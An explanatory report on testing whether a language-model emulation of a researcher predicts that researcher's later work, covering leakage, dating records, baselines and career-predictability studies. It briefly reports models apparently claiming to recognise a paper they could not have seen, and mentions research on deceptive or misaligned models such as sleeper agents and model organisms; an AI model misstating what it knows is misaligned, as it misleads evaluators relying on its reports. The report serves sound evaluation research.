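# Testing whether a model of a researcher predicts that researcher's later work

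## What the test is and why it was proposed

A temporal holdout test hides the later part of a dated record from a model and measures how well the model predicts it. Suppose a model receives everything one researcher wrote up to the end of 2023, including papers, blog posts, transcripts of talks, and perhaps private notes. It then predicts what the researcher will work on and argue over the next two years, and a judge compares the predictions with what the researcher published in 2024 and 2025. The end of 2023 is the cutoff date, and the model may not receive any information from after it. The following two years are the holdout period, and any paper or post from that period that the model has to predict is a target paper. Sometimes later information reaches the model anyway, through its training or a search tool. This is called leakage, and it can allow the model to recall the researcher's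 later work instead of predicting it.

The model under test is an emulation, a model built to produce what one researcher would think or write. Developers make today's emulations by adapting a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with the researcher's writings. Interest in emulations comes largely from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some people in the field hope to run many copies of good researchers, and they would need evidence that the copies reason as the originals do.

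### The case for emulating researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that alignment research has more promising directions than people to work on them. One long-standing idea for closing the gap is uploading, which would copy a human mind onto a computer by scanning the brain. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one such plan, presents uploading as a third option besides slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, because uploaded researchers could be run faster.

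*Project “MIRI as a Service”*, a forum post from early 2023, proposed what it called a poor man's version of uploading a human brain, which nobody can do. The method is to collect everything a person ever wrote, train the best available language model further on it, and repeat whenever a better model comes out. The post is named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in AI alignment. *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2025) returns to the idea, using MIRI's co-founder as the example. It describes hypothetical teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers, and a digital Yudkowsky who would run huge numbers of tests on each new AI system.

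Modelling a known researcher is attractive for more than speed, because colleagues already have years of evidence about how that person thinks. A fast researcher whose motives nobody understands could make the safety problem worse. The uploading discussion includes a similar suggestion, that a copy derived from a human might carry a better guarantee of alignment than a language model does. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) goes further and argues that, in a certain limit, an emulation could stay essentially perfectly aligned with its original. However, these arguments are about faithful copies of a mind. They apply to a language model given someone's essays only to the extent that it reproduces the person's reasoning as well as their vocabulary, so one would have to check how far it does.

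The early reports are mixed, and they come from the builders themselves. Turchin (2024), in *Sideloading*, described a model of himself that he made by giving a language model a book-length description of his life. He estimated its accuracy on facts about him at 70 percent, its match to his style and personality at 20 percent, and its capacity for "brilliant insights", by which he meant new and valuable ideas in his own manner, at near zero. Someone who replied to the 2025 Yudkowsky post often has a language model comment on drafts in Yudkowsky's voice, and similarly finds that the comments lack the unusual insight Yudkowsky himself gives. If these impressions are right, a quiz on biography would make an emulation look much better than it is. Alignment researchers want new ideas from it, and a person's later work records their new ideas.

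Laboratories have meanwhile automated some research without modelling a particular person. Wen and colleagues built agents from general-purpose models to work on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The agents propose ideas, run experiments and iterate, and Wen and colleagues report that they outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on the same problem. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on successors built with Claude Opus 4.8. Each takes one alignment failure at a time, searches the literature, proposes a method and trains a target model for about 30 minutes to see whether the method helps.

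This weakens the argument based on researchers' scarce time, since general models now do some of their work, but it doesn't weaken the argument based on trust. Anthropic chose tasks where an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. One reason it gives is that an automated researcher can be dangerous where people's flawed judgement would let its errors pass. Much of alignment research has no such benchmark. There, a system that reasons like a person whose judgement others already trust would still be useful, if someone can show that it reasons this way.

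### How a language model comes to imitate someone

A language model learns to predict the next token, a fragment of text, from the text before it. In pretraining, its developer trains it on an enormous general corpus, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes and challenges a common assumption that pretraining produces a capable but neutral text predictor, whose values the later stages then shape.

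Post-training can make a model worse at emulating a particular person. In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern (2025) proposes models that each emulate a single user, and complains that current chatbots imitate him poorly despite his very large body of published writing. GPT-3, from 2020, seemed to him to capture "Gwern" better than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026. He blames the assistant personality that post-training imposes. He did not measure the difference, but his judgement gives a reason to doubt that a newer and more capable model is automatically a better emulation.

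Fine-tuning is one of the two main ways to make a general model resemble a person. It continues the model's training on a smaller set of texts, which changes the model's weights. *Making of #IAN* describes an early example, in which a doctoral student fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available model, on about 50 megabytes of his own emails, chat messages and notes from roughly a decade. The fine-tuned model produced loose strings of thoughts that looked to him much like his unedited notes. It was poor at answering questions and tended to respond to one with many more questions.

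Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged and places the material in its input, which is limited by the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Turchin's file of facts about himself ran to about 300,000 tokens and his file of memories to about 800,000, so models with windows of 100,000 or 200,000 tokens could take only a shortened version of the facts and none of the memories. A common workaround is retrieval, in which software searches a larger store and adds to the prompt any passages that seem relevant. With either method, an emulation may perform badly because the relevant part of the record was missing from its input.

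A model's output also varies between runs, because software draws each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns. When the maker of #IAN had it complete a sentence about the capital of Spain, the first draw gave Seville and the second Madrid. Sixty-four draws give many more chances of a lucky hit than one does, so testers have to fix the number of attempts in advance.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Confusing it with the test's cutoff date can ruin a result. Suppose a tester gives a model a researcher's writings up to the end of 2023, but the underlying model has a knowledge cutoff in the middle of 2025. The researcher's 2024 papers may already have shaped the model's weights, and fine-tuning on the older writings does not guarantee that the influence of the 2024 papers disappears.

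### From backtesting to a test of one researcher

The logic of the test is older than language models. In finance, analysts backtest a trading rule by running it on past prices, letting it use on each day only what traders knew that day, and calculating what it would have earned. Finance papers call the distortion caused by using future information lookahead bias. Forecasters also need to test their methods on past events, because the outcomes are already known and waiting for new ones can take years.

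Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, applied this to language models in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. He calls a model "vintage" if it was trained only on material up to a chosen date. From here on, this report uses "vintage" only for cutoffs decades or centuries back, and calls the general kind a point-in-time model. The first use he proposes for such models is backtesting forecasting methods. One would take a model trained on data up to 2019, add the search tools and reasoning procedures under study, and score its forecasts of events up to 2024. Evans was especially interested in the first year of the pandemic. He thought a forecaster might be excused for missing the outbreak, but he wanted to know whether the model could predict the next six months once evidence began to accumulate, at a time when human forecasters often went wrong.

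In Evans's other test, which concerns invention, a model trained up to 1989 would try to come up with ideas from the following 35 years that are now known to be good, such as the web, quantum computing and behavioural economics. He also suggested measuring originality by how surprising a new text is to a model from just before it, with special relativity as one of his examples. These proposals respond to the difficulty of finding a standard to score against. Human graders may be unable to tell whether a proposal is good, and few problems have rules, like those of a board game, that let a computer check the answer. History is a third source of examples, though Evans conceded that it is never entirely clean, since what survives depends on what later people cared about. A researcher's archive has the same problem, because abandoned drafts tend to disappear.

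In Evans's tests, the 1989 model does well if it reaches a good idea, no matter who actually had it, while an emulation has to reach the ideas that this particular researcher had, including the mistaken ones. A system that, given the 2023 record, proposed a better research programme than the researcher's own would score poorly as an emulation, even though it would be valuable.

Published papers leave out most of the work behind them; years of thought can go into ten pages. To address this, a separate proposal was for alignment researchers to record themselves at work, so that future models could learn to imitate the process as well as the product. The recordings could include document edit histories, keystrokes, screen video, meetings, and spoken commentary while working. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher who had filmed himself working on a small problem, estimated that narrating his thoughts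 would make ordinary work take 10 to 20 percent longer. Recording also raises privacy concerns, especially for colleagues who never agreed to it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists scarce data among the practical ways automating alignment research could fail, and rates those practical failures as extremely serious.

Records of this sort would also make small holdout tests possible. With an edit history, a model can be given a half-finished document and asked to predict the author's next change. *Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user* (2026) describes early work on a similar test. Its author had recorded about eight hours of his own screen, and planned to hold back stretches of it and ask a model, for instance, which of ten posts he would click on. Such a test covers minutes instead of years and yields far more predictions to score, but success at predicting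 clicks is little evidence that a model can predict someone's next research programme.

No published text seems to propose or report the full test for an alignment researcher, in which a model is given the researcher's record up to a cutoff date and checked against their later work. The closest proposal is a comment under *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, which suggests comparing the emulation's answers with the researcher's own and having the researcher rate how good a substitute it is. That comparison has no cutoff date. Its advantage is that the researcher and the model face the same question at the same moment, whereas later papers also depend on funding, collaborators and events that no record from 2023 contains. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the questions, and a flattering or exaggerated portrayal may bias the researcher's rating. Researchers produce their later work for reasons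 unrelated to the test.

Existing tests cover parts of this one. *MUSES* (2026) takes a researcher's past papers and asks a retrieval system to rank the older literature that the next paper they lead will draw on. One task in *Proof of Time* is to infer a professor's near-future focus from publications between 2021 and 2024. The closest test on alignment papers, *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026), hid everything but the main finding of four recent papers and asked seven language models to propose the missing experiments. It did not use any individual researcher's record. With 64 proposals per attempt, the models together recovered all eight hidden items from one paper but only two of seven from another.

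### Three questions behind one score

If an emulation built on the 2023 record predicts a paper on detecting deception from a model's internal activity, and the researcher publishes such a paper in 2025, the match alone does not show why the prediction succeeded.

A model may predict a researcher's later work because the record contains an unfinished argument that pointed that way, or shows a habit of returning to a certain kind of problem. Guo, Ye and colleagues, in *Individual Turing Test*, examine how well a model captures a person without using forecasts. They draw on more than ten years of a volunteer's private messages and ask acquaintances to pick, from a pool of candidates, the reply that most plausibly comes from the volunteer. Recognisable replies are evidence that a model resembles the person in conversation, but they don't show whether it would also choose the same research problems.

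A high score may only show that the researcher works on popular problems. If half the researcher's colleagues were moving toward deception detection in 2023, anyone who read the literature could have predicted that the researcher would too. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) tests forecasts of this kind, made from the earlier papers on a topic. Testing a model of a researcher therefore requires comparing it with a field-only baseline, which is a forecast that uses the field's literature without the researcher's own record. The amount by which the record improves on this baseline is the person-specific gain.

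Restricting the input to old papers does not ensure that the model hasn't seen the later ones, because the underlying model may have encountered them in pretraining, as the same study of topic forecasts warns. This is difficult to check. In the experiment on alignment papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that they recognised *Alignment Pretraining*, and the experimenter marked them as having memorised it. A reader objected that Haiku 4.5 had come out before the paper did, and that Sonnet's stated knowledge cutoff was also earlier. The experimenter conceded having reported wrong cutoff dates and tried another check, giving each model a paper's title and asking for its authors. No model named any of the authors for *Alignment Pretraining*, so the earlier claims of recognition were probably invented.

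For another of the four papers, *Conditional Misalignment*, three models named four of the five authors. The experimenter attributes this to a well-known earlier paper on a related subject, which most of the team had written and which fell within the models' training period. The models missed Dubinski, whom they did not associate with the earlier paper. The check was designed to catch a memorised paper, but here it detected knowledge of who works on what, which an emulation is supposed to have.

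## Choosing what to predict, and how predictable research careers are

A research paper results from many decisions, and a model may predict some of them and miss others, so testers have to decide in advance which parts of the later work count. The deception-detection paper can serve as an example again, this time with invented contents. In 2025 the researcher asks whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, can still detect lies told in the middle of a long task rather than in answers to quiz questions. She trains a probe on quiz answers and tries it on long tasks, where its accuracy falls from 95 to 60 percent. She concludes that the probe had learned to recognise the quiz format. Later that year she criticises a colleague's plan to use such probes as a safety check.

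| Layer of the work | In the example | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Detecting deception from internal activity | The field |
| Question | Do probes that work on quiz answers also work in long tasks? | The person, within what the field has left open |
| Method | Train on one kind of lie, test on another | The field's tools and the person's habits, about equally |
| Result | Accuracy falls from 95 to 60 percent | Facts about the world |
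| Interpretation | The probe learned the quiz format | The person |
| Judgement of others' work | The colleague's safety check is premature | The person |

The last column is a rough judgement and would differ in another discipline. In particle physics, for example, a few large machines largely determine which methods everyone uses.

Results need the most care. A tester who gives credit for predicting the fall to 60 percent is rewarding knowledge of neural networks, and a stranger with the same knowledge would do as well. But if the researcher wrote down a guess before running the experiment, a good emulation should reproduce that guess, even if it was wrong.

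Judgements of other people's work are practical to predict because there are many of them. Someone who publishes two papers a year may write fifty reviews, replies and comments in the same time, and each responds to a text that the tester can show to the model. These judgements are also close to what people in alignment want from an emulation, since its appeal depends on trust in the original researcher's judgement. Splitting up the problem in ways like this is already common. For example, *PreScience*, a 2026 benchmark for forecasting AI research, has seven tasks.

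### Open and conditional prediction

In an open prediction, the emulation receives the researcher's record up to the end of 2023 and has to predict everything about her next work, from the topic to the conclusion. In a conditional prediction, the tester gives the emulation a question she took up, along with what people knew at the time, and the emulation has to predict what she would say about the question.

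In the example, an open test might ask for her likely papers of 2024 and 2025, with a probability for each. Suppose the emulation understands her fairly well. It gives a 30 percent chance to a paper on detecting deception. If she does write on that topic, it gives 20 percent to the question about long tasks. Given the question, it puts 50 percent on her method; given the method, 60 percent on a sharp fall in accuracy; and given the fall, 70 percent on her blaming the quiz format. The probability it assigns to the whole paper is the product of these:

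0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.013

So an emulation that would predict her interpretation correctly seven times in ten would, on average, predict the complete paper about once in eighty attempts. A judge who accepts only complete matches would mark almost every attempt as a failure.

In the conditional version, the emulation gets her question, her method and the two accuracy figures, and predicts what she concludes. The first four factors drop out, leaving only the 0.7. The chance events in funding and collaboration that helped decide which project she took up drop out too.

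The drawback is that the accuracy figures date from 2025, so including them is a deliberate exception to the cutoff date. The tester therefore has to list exactly what is included and give the same material to every forecast in the comparison. A question's wording can also give the answer away. "Why might a probe fail outside the quiz format?" contains her conclusion, while "What do these figures show?" does not. It would help to have someone who has not read her answers write the questions.

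Drawing the questions from published papers creates a less obvious problem. People tend to publish when they have something striking to say, so a model could do well by guessing that the answer is surprising, without knowing anything about the researcher. The tester can reduce this problem by including questions to which her answer was unsurprising, which are easier to find in comment threads than in journals.

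Which version matters more depends on what people will use the emulation for. Someone who wants to consult it about a problem needs it to do well on conditional questions. A laboratory that wants a hundred copies to choose their own projects would also need evidence from open questions.

### Why a perfect emulation would still miss

The paper a researcher published is one of several she could have published. Suppose that at the end of 2023 she had three projects in mind, with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent of becoming her next paper, and that the outcome depended on small events, such as a conversation at a conference or a failed first experiment. A perfect emulation of her would assign the right probabilities, but it could not determine which project she would publish.

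If the perfect emulation chooses as she does, at random with the same chances, the probability that its choice matches hers is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Suppose a researcher has a 50 percent chance of choosing her most likely next project. A model that always predicts that project will match her choice about half the time. A model that picks each project as often as she would will match less often, even though it behaves more like her. Counting matches therefore favours the model that ignores the variety in her choices. Both models' expected scores are far below 100 percent, so a result of 35 percent may look poor and still be most of what anyone could achieve.

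The figure of 38 percent is also the chance that she would agree with herself if 2024 could happen twice. A tester can't rerun the year, but can ask a living researcher a set of questions like those in the conditional test, then ask them again some weeks later without showing her the earlier replies. The judge who compares the emulation's answers with hers also compares her two sets of answers, by the same standard. Her rate of agreement with herself estimates the ceiling for an emulation that varies as much as she does. If she matches herself on 38 percent of questions and the emulation matches her on 30 percent, the emulation has reached about four-fifths of that ceiling.

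An emulation that always gives the researcher's most likely answer can score higher than her self-agreement rate, so a score slightly above that rate is not a sign of error. The square of the largest probability cannot exceed the sum of all the squares, so the largest probability cannot exceed the square root of that sum. If she agrees with herself 38 percent of the time, the ceiling for this emulation is between 38 and 62 percent.

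If she remembers her first answers, she may repeat them, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. A longer wait gives her time to change her mind, which makes it too low. She also can't answer in 2026 as she would have in 2023, because she now knows how things turned out, so the tester needs fresh questions, and a good number of them. With 20 questions, the standard error on 38 percent is about 11 percentage points, and with 100 it is still about 5. Ideally the tester would measure the ceiling separately for each layer, because her opinion of a familiar kind of argument may hardly vary from month to month, while her next project could depend on a single conversation.

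Asking the researcher twice what she will do next does not work for open prediction, because it measures how stable her plans are, while the uncertainty lies largely in events. A partial substitute is to have her make a sealed forecast, a prediction fixed and time-stamped before the work it concerns exists. If she did not foresee her own 2025 paper, it would be unreasonable to fault the emulation for missing it.

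### How far physicists move during a career

How variable the choice of topic is can be studied in publication data, and researchers in a field known as the science of science have done so, mostly for physics. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, used papers that appeared in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009. Each paper carries codes from a standard classification, which divides physics into 67 broad topics. For each of 14,715 authors with at least 16 papers, they averaged the codes of the first eight papers into a list of topic weights, *g*₁, and those of the last eight into another, *g*₂. They then calculated the change of interest, *J*, as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

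*J* = 1 − (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (‖*g*₁‖ ‖*g*₂‖)

*J* is 0 when the early and late papers cover the same topics in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no topic in common. For example, a physicist whose early papers were split evenly between superconductivity and magnetism, and whose late papers were split evenly between magnetism and nuclear structure, would have a *J* of 0.5.

Most of the physicists changed little, and the share of physicists fell exponentially as *J* rose, though a few moved to entirely different areas. The pattern held when Jia and colleagues used six or ten papers at each end of the career, and when they compared neighbouring runs of papers.

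A forecast that a researcher will stay in the same broad topic will often be right, even though it requires no understanding of the person. An emulation's topic predictions should therefore count in its favor only to the extent that they are more accurate than that forecast. The 67 codes are also coarse, so a physicist can take up a completely new question without changing codes.

To find out what produces the exponential pattern, Jia and colleagues altered the publication records and measured *J* again. They treated each combination of codes on a paper as one research subject. Physicists return to a few core subjects much more often than to the rest. When the team kept only the first paper on each subject, moderate changes became the most common. Physicists also prefer subjects they studied recently to older ones. Shuffling the order of the papers removed this preference and made large changes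 much rarer. New subjects tend to be close to the old ones. When the team replaced the subjects with random ones, most physicists appeared to have changed a great deal.

They then built a model that reproduces the pattern, borrowing Isaac Newton's image of himself as a boy looking for shells on the seashore.

1. The shore is a line of sites. Each site has a 20 percent chance of holding a pile of shells. Most piles are small and a few are very large.
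2. A walker, who represents a scientist, starts at a random site and moves one step left or right with equal probability.
3. On reaching a pile, the walker takes one shell, which counts as publishing one paper. All shells in a pile represent the same research subject.
4. Every stretch of 35 sites has a pool of three topics, and the next stretch shares two of them. Each pile takes its subject from three random draws on the local pool, with repeats allowed.
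5. The walk ends after a number of steps that the model draws from a distribution of career lengths.

The walker keeps crossing the same ground, so it returns to the same piles until they run out and meets new topics only gradually. The simulated careers had a distribution of *J* similar to the real one, and the match was closer when Jia and colleagues replaced the artificial subjects with those of real physicists chosen at random.

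Every step in this model is random. The model reproduces how far physicists as a group drift from where they started, but it can't predict which way a particular physicist will go. A pattern across 14,715 people can be quite exact and still be of little use for forecasting one person's work, beyond suggesting that the change will be small.

References show a researcher's topics in finer detail than classification codes do. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the same society's journals. For each physicist, they linked any two papers that cited a common source, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters. They counted clusters of three or more papers as major topics, and physicists most often had about four. For half of the physicists, the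 three largest clusters held over 70 percent of their papers.

These physicists moved back and forth between their topics. The chance that their next paper would be on a different major topic from the last rose until about the twentieth year of a career. It was also higher for physicists who started in the 1970s than for those who started a few decades earlier, although the number of topics per person had barely changed. An emulation given the papers from the first half of such a career could probably list most of the topics of the second half. A two-year holdout period tests the harder task of predicting which topic comes next, and when.

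Zeng and colleagues describe their own random-walk model in the 2018 preprint of the study. The model moves across a network of all the papers in the data. Before each new paper, the simulated physicist has a 0.6 probability of jumping back to one of their earlier papers, chosen at random. The new paper is then normally a direct neighbour, but has a 0.2 probability of being one link further away. To compare the 0.2 with real careers, they calculated the share of each physicist's papers that had no references in common with any of that person's earlier ones. The most common share was around one in five. These papers are presumably the hardest for an emulation to predict.

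The model would not work as a forecasting tool as it stands. Its network includes papers up to 2010, and the description includes no rule to prevent a simulated physicist in 1970 from moving to a paper published in 1995. This doesn't matter when comparing statistical patterns, but in a holdout test it would leak future information into the predictions.

### Which papers turn out to matter

A tester may want to give more weight to important papers, because an emulation should capture a researcher's best work, but no one can predict when that work will come. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues examined 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. The paper that had the most citations ten years after publication was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of a physicist's papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for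 the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same pattern in further data on creative careers.

A researcher's most cited paper tends to come in the early or middle years of their career. The number of papers they write in each period is enough to explain this, because the timing looked the same when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers. A two-year holdout period may therefore contain a researcher's best work or nothing of note, and the citations of their earlier papers cannot be used to predict which.

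Some people's papers consistently receive more citations than others'. Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as the product *Q* × *p*. *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays the same throughout their career, while *p* is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, they estimated variances of 0.21 for *Q* and 0.93 for *p*, so about four-fifths of the combined variance comes from the random draw.

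They also used *Q* to forecast individual physicists' h-index, which is 30 for someone who has 30 papers with at least 30 citations each. They estimated *Q* from a physicist's first 20 papers and predicted the h-index after 40. For 71 percent of physicists with long records, the true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction. The figure was 81 percent when they used the first 50 papers to predict the h-index after 70. If the errors were normally distributed and the model's uncertainty estimates were correct, it would have been about 95 percent. The model was therefore overconfident, even though it only had to predict a single number that can never fall, and not the content of the papers.

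Other researchers have questioned what *Q* represents. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts that *Q* explains differences between scientists, but argues that it misses changes within a career, in which someone may do much better than usual for a time. According to *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), a model in which authors copy citations at random from other papers' reference lists could also account for the consistent differences between scientists. If so, a high *Q* need not reflect ability. To find out whether an emulation predicted the important papers, a tester would do better to ask experts which papers are important than to rely on citation counts.

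### From many careers to one

*Data-driven predictions in the science of science* (Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra, 2017) reviewed how far anyone can predict what scientists will discover, who will discover it and when. In a later talk, Clauset (2021) summed up the answer as "predictability depends on context". He called science "very unpredictable" in an interview for Pacific Standard's *Science Funding Prioritizes Past Success—and That's a Problem*, though according to the article the overall distribution of citations is quite predictable. The physics data also show stable patterns for the group and wide uncertainty about each member.

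In an interview for Northeastern University's *Predicting discoveries*, Sinatra compared some discoveries to the last missing piece of a puzzle and contrasted them with penicillin, whose importance nobody recognised for 15 years. Much of the field can foresee a paper that supplies a missing piece, so predicting it is weak evidence that an emulation has captured the author. A discovery like penicillin depends on an accident that no record contains. The useful target papers lie between these extremes, where informed colleagues would have disagreed about what to do and the researcher's own habits of thought decided the matter.

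Other people also influence what a researcher chooses to work on. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024) found in *Collaboration and topic switches in science* that the probability of starting on a new topic rises with the number of previous collaborators. A model given only the researcher's own papers may therefore miss the most likely source of her next change of topic.

Institutions can block a change that a researcher wants to make. Earlier work found that established scientists face a penalty when they move to a new field, perhaps because they leave behind their expertise, contacts and reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty already at admission to doctoral programmes, when applicants have little of these to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, though the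 evidence is only suggestive. If an emulation correctly predicts that a researcher wants to move into biology but a committee turns her down, the test will still record a miss. Where grant applications or research plans survive, the tester can score the prediction against those as well as the publications.

Rewards are not a clear basis for predicting changes of direction, because the evidence on them conflicts. *Become a better you* (2021) reports that the further scientists move from their original area, the more their citations tend to rise. Zeng and colleagues found that the more often physicists switch topics, the fewer citations they receive per paper. The two results may be compatible, since the first concerns the distance between early and late work and the second concerns movement back and forth between consecutive papers. Neither provides a rule for when a given person will switch.

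Most of these figures come from physicists who stayed in research long enough to publish 16, 20 or 50 papers. Alignment is a younger field, much of its work appears as blog posts, and its researchers may change topics faster or slower than physicists do. A tester can get a first estimate for a particular researcher by measuring how much that person's topics changed between earlier pairs of years. If they changed very little, the open questions about topic will be easy and uninformative, and the test should consist mainly of conditional questions about interpretation and judgement.

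## Assembling a dated record of one researcher

Before running the test, the tester has to sort a researcher's output into the record, which the emulation may read, and the holdout, which it has to predict. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the person's papers, posts, comments, talks, reviews, code and notes.
2. Give each item the earliest date on which its content existed.
3. Fix the cutoff date.
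4. Assign each item to the record or the holdout, and set aside any item that fits neither.

The record has to include ideas the researcher never pursued. Suppose the researcher who studies deception detection wrote down twelve project ideas in 2023 and pursued one. If the tester keeps only the note that led to a paper, because it now looks important, the selection reveals her next project. A list of "selected publications" from her current website has the same problem. To avoid it, the tester can keep everything that meets a rule someone could have applied on the cutoff date, such as "every post longer than 300 words".

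Databases sometimes merge the work of people who share a name. *PreScience* covers too many authors to check by hand, so it uses an algorithm to tell them apart. If the test covers one living researcher, the tester can ask her to check the list of her work and add anything she wrote under a pseudonym.

The tester should also avoid choosing a cutoff date to make the later work seem predictable. The test is easier if the cutoff falls just after the researcher announces a new research programme than if it falls just before.

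### Several dates for one piece of work

According to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), authors may have written a published paper six to twelve months before it appears, but a preprint, which they post online themselves, only a few weeks before. If a tester takes all the target papers from journals, most of those from the first six to twelve months of a two-year holdout period will be papers the researcher wrote before the cutoff. Predicting them shows that the emulation can identify what she was already working on, which is easier than predicting what she would do next.

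The preprint's date is not always the earliest either. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found that computer scientists usually post the preprint before formal publication, but some post it afterwards. The tester should take the earliest date for which there is evidence, which may come from a submission record, a draft's version history or the first entry in a code repository. Many projects begin with a conversation that leaves no trace, so the tester has to choose an observable event, such as the first draft, and use it for every project.

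The record can include an item only in a version that existed by the cutoff. An item is a fair target for prediction only if its content did not yet exist at the cutoff. The table applies these rules to some invented items, with the cutoff at the end of 2023.

| Item | Dates | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post on probes | Posted June 2023, revised 2025 | Record, in the 2023 wording |
| Conference paper | Preprint October 2023, published May 2024 | Record, in the preprint version |
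| Journal paper without a preprint | Submitted September 2023, published March 2024 | Record if she still has the submitted manuscript, otherwise neither |
| Talk announcing a dataset of model lies | November 2023 | Record |
| Paper presenting that dataset | First draft April 2024 | Holdout, marked as announced |
| Her reply to a comment on the blog post | March 2024 | Holdout |

A researcher can also publish the same argument more than once. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, published a long report in 2021 and later a shorter version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, which he made public while it was still forthcoming in an Oxford University Press collection. A tester who dated the chapter by the book could mistake it for new work, and an emulation could then "predict" it by summarising the report. A fair test would use only what the later version adds.

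### Later information under an old date

A revision can leak later views into a document that still carries its original date. In the long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5 percent. The title page still gives April 2021 as the date, but the abstract now includes a May 2022 note that raises the estimate to more than 10 percent. If a test with a cutoff at the end of 2021 used the current file, the emulation could see Carlsmith's later estimate. A careful tester would notice this revision because Carlsmith labelled it, but many authors revise posts without a label.

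In their forecasting benchmark, *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li and colleagues sort papers by the date of first submission, so that a revision cannot move an old paper into the holdout. They add that testers need to check separately what text was available at each cutoff. For papers on arXiv, the main preprint server in computer science, the tester can download the last version from before the cutoff. LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish much of their work, periodically saves revisions of posts, so an author may be able to recover the old wording.

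A web page can also contain later information when its main text has not changed. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 article about North Korean missiles whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but discussed Finland's entry into NATO in 2023.

Web pages that host alignment research have the same problem. The post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes deliberately creating AI systems with dangerous flaws to study them. Its Alignment Forum page also includes a later review, which calls this kind of experiment "very fruitful" and names two of the papers that followed, *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. A tester who saved the whole page would give the emulation the titles of likely target papers. The record should contain only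 the post and the comments written before the cutoff.

Numbers can also leak later information. If a list of the researcher's 2023 papers shows that one has 900 citations by 2026 and the rest about 20, the emulation can use the difference to predict which line of work she and others continued. *PreScience* prevents this by calculating each author's citation count, h-index and number of papers as they stood when the target paper came out. A profile or biography from 2026 may also leak information by naming her new topic.

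Missing items can be informative too. El Lahib and colleagues found a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war. The timeline would help a model answer a question from 2021 about whether war would break out. Similarly, a publication list from 2026 with no follow-up to a 2023 project suggests that the researcher abandoned it.

### Announcements and coauthors

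Researchers often say what they will do next. The model organisms posts advertise jobs at Anthropic working on the programme. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Evan Hubinger discusses *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as papers he worked on under that programme. *Introducing Alignment Stress Testing at Anthropic* lists projects that a team planned to do.

An announcement made before the cutoff belongs in the record and is not leakage. However, an emulation that repeats it shows only that it can find a plan in a text. The emulation would also score far above a field-only baseline without the announcement, and the difference would look like insight into the researcher. The tester should therefore mark announced projects and report their scores separately. These projects are still useful for conditional prediction, because announcing a programme does not reveal what the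 researcher will conclude from the experiments.

Coauthors can reveal a project too. If the tester adds papers by the researcher's collaborators as background but applies the cutoff only to her own work, a collaborator's paper from March 2024 might mention "ongoing joint work on lies in long tasks" and give away the topic. The names of a target paper's coauthors are also information from after the cutoff. Telling the emulation that her next paper is with two robotics specialists would let it predict much of the rest.

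### Whose thinking a coauthored paper shows

Most papers have several authors, so someone other than the researcher may have written a given sentence. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, estimated who wrote what from the files scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets them define their own shortcuts, called macros. If a macro from an author's earlier papers appears in a joint paper, the method credits it to that author. In one 2012 paper, it credited 40 macros to Lindner and 8 to Huber, and so estimated that Lindner had done five-sixths of the writing.

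Yang and colleagues applied the method to 730,914 papers. First authors concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors, often the senior members of a team, concentrated on introductions and discussions. Contributions fell steeply down the author list in computer science but hardly changed in economics, where authors usually appear in alphabetical order.

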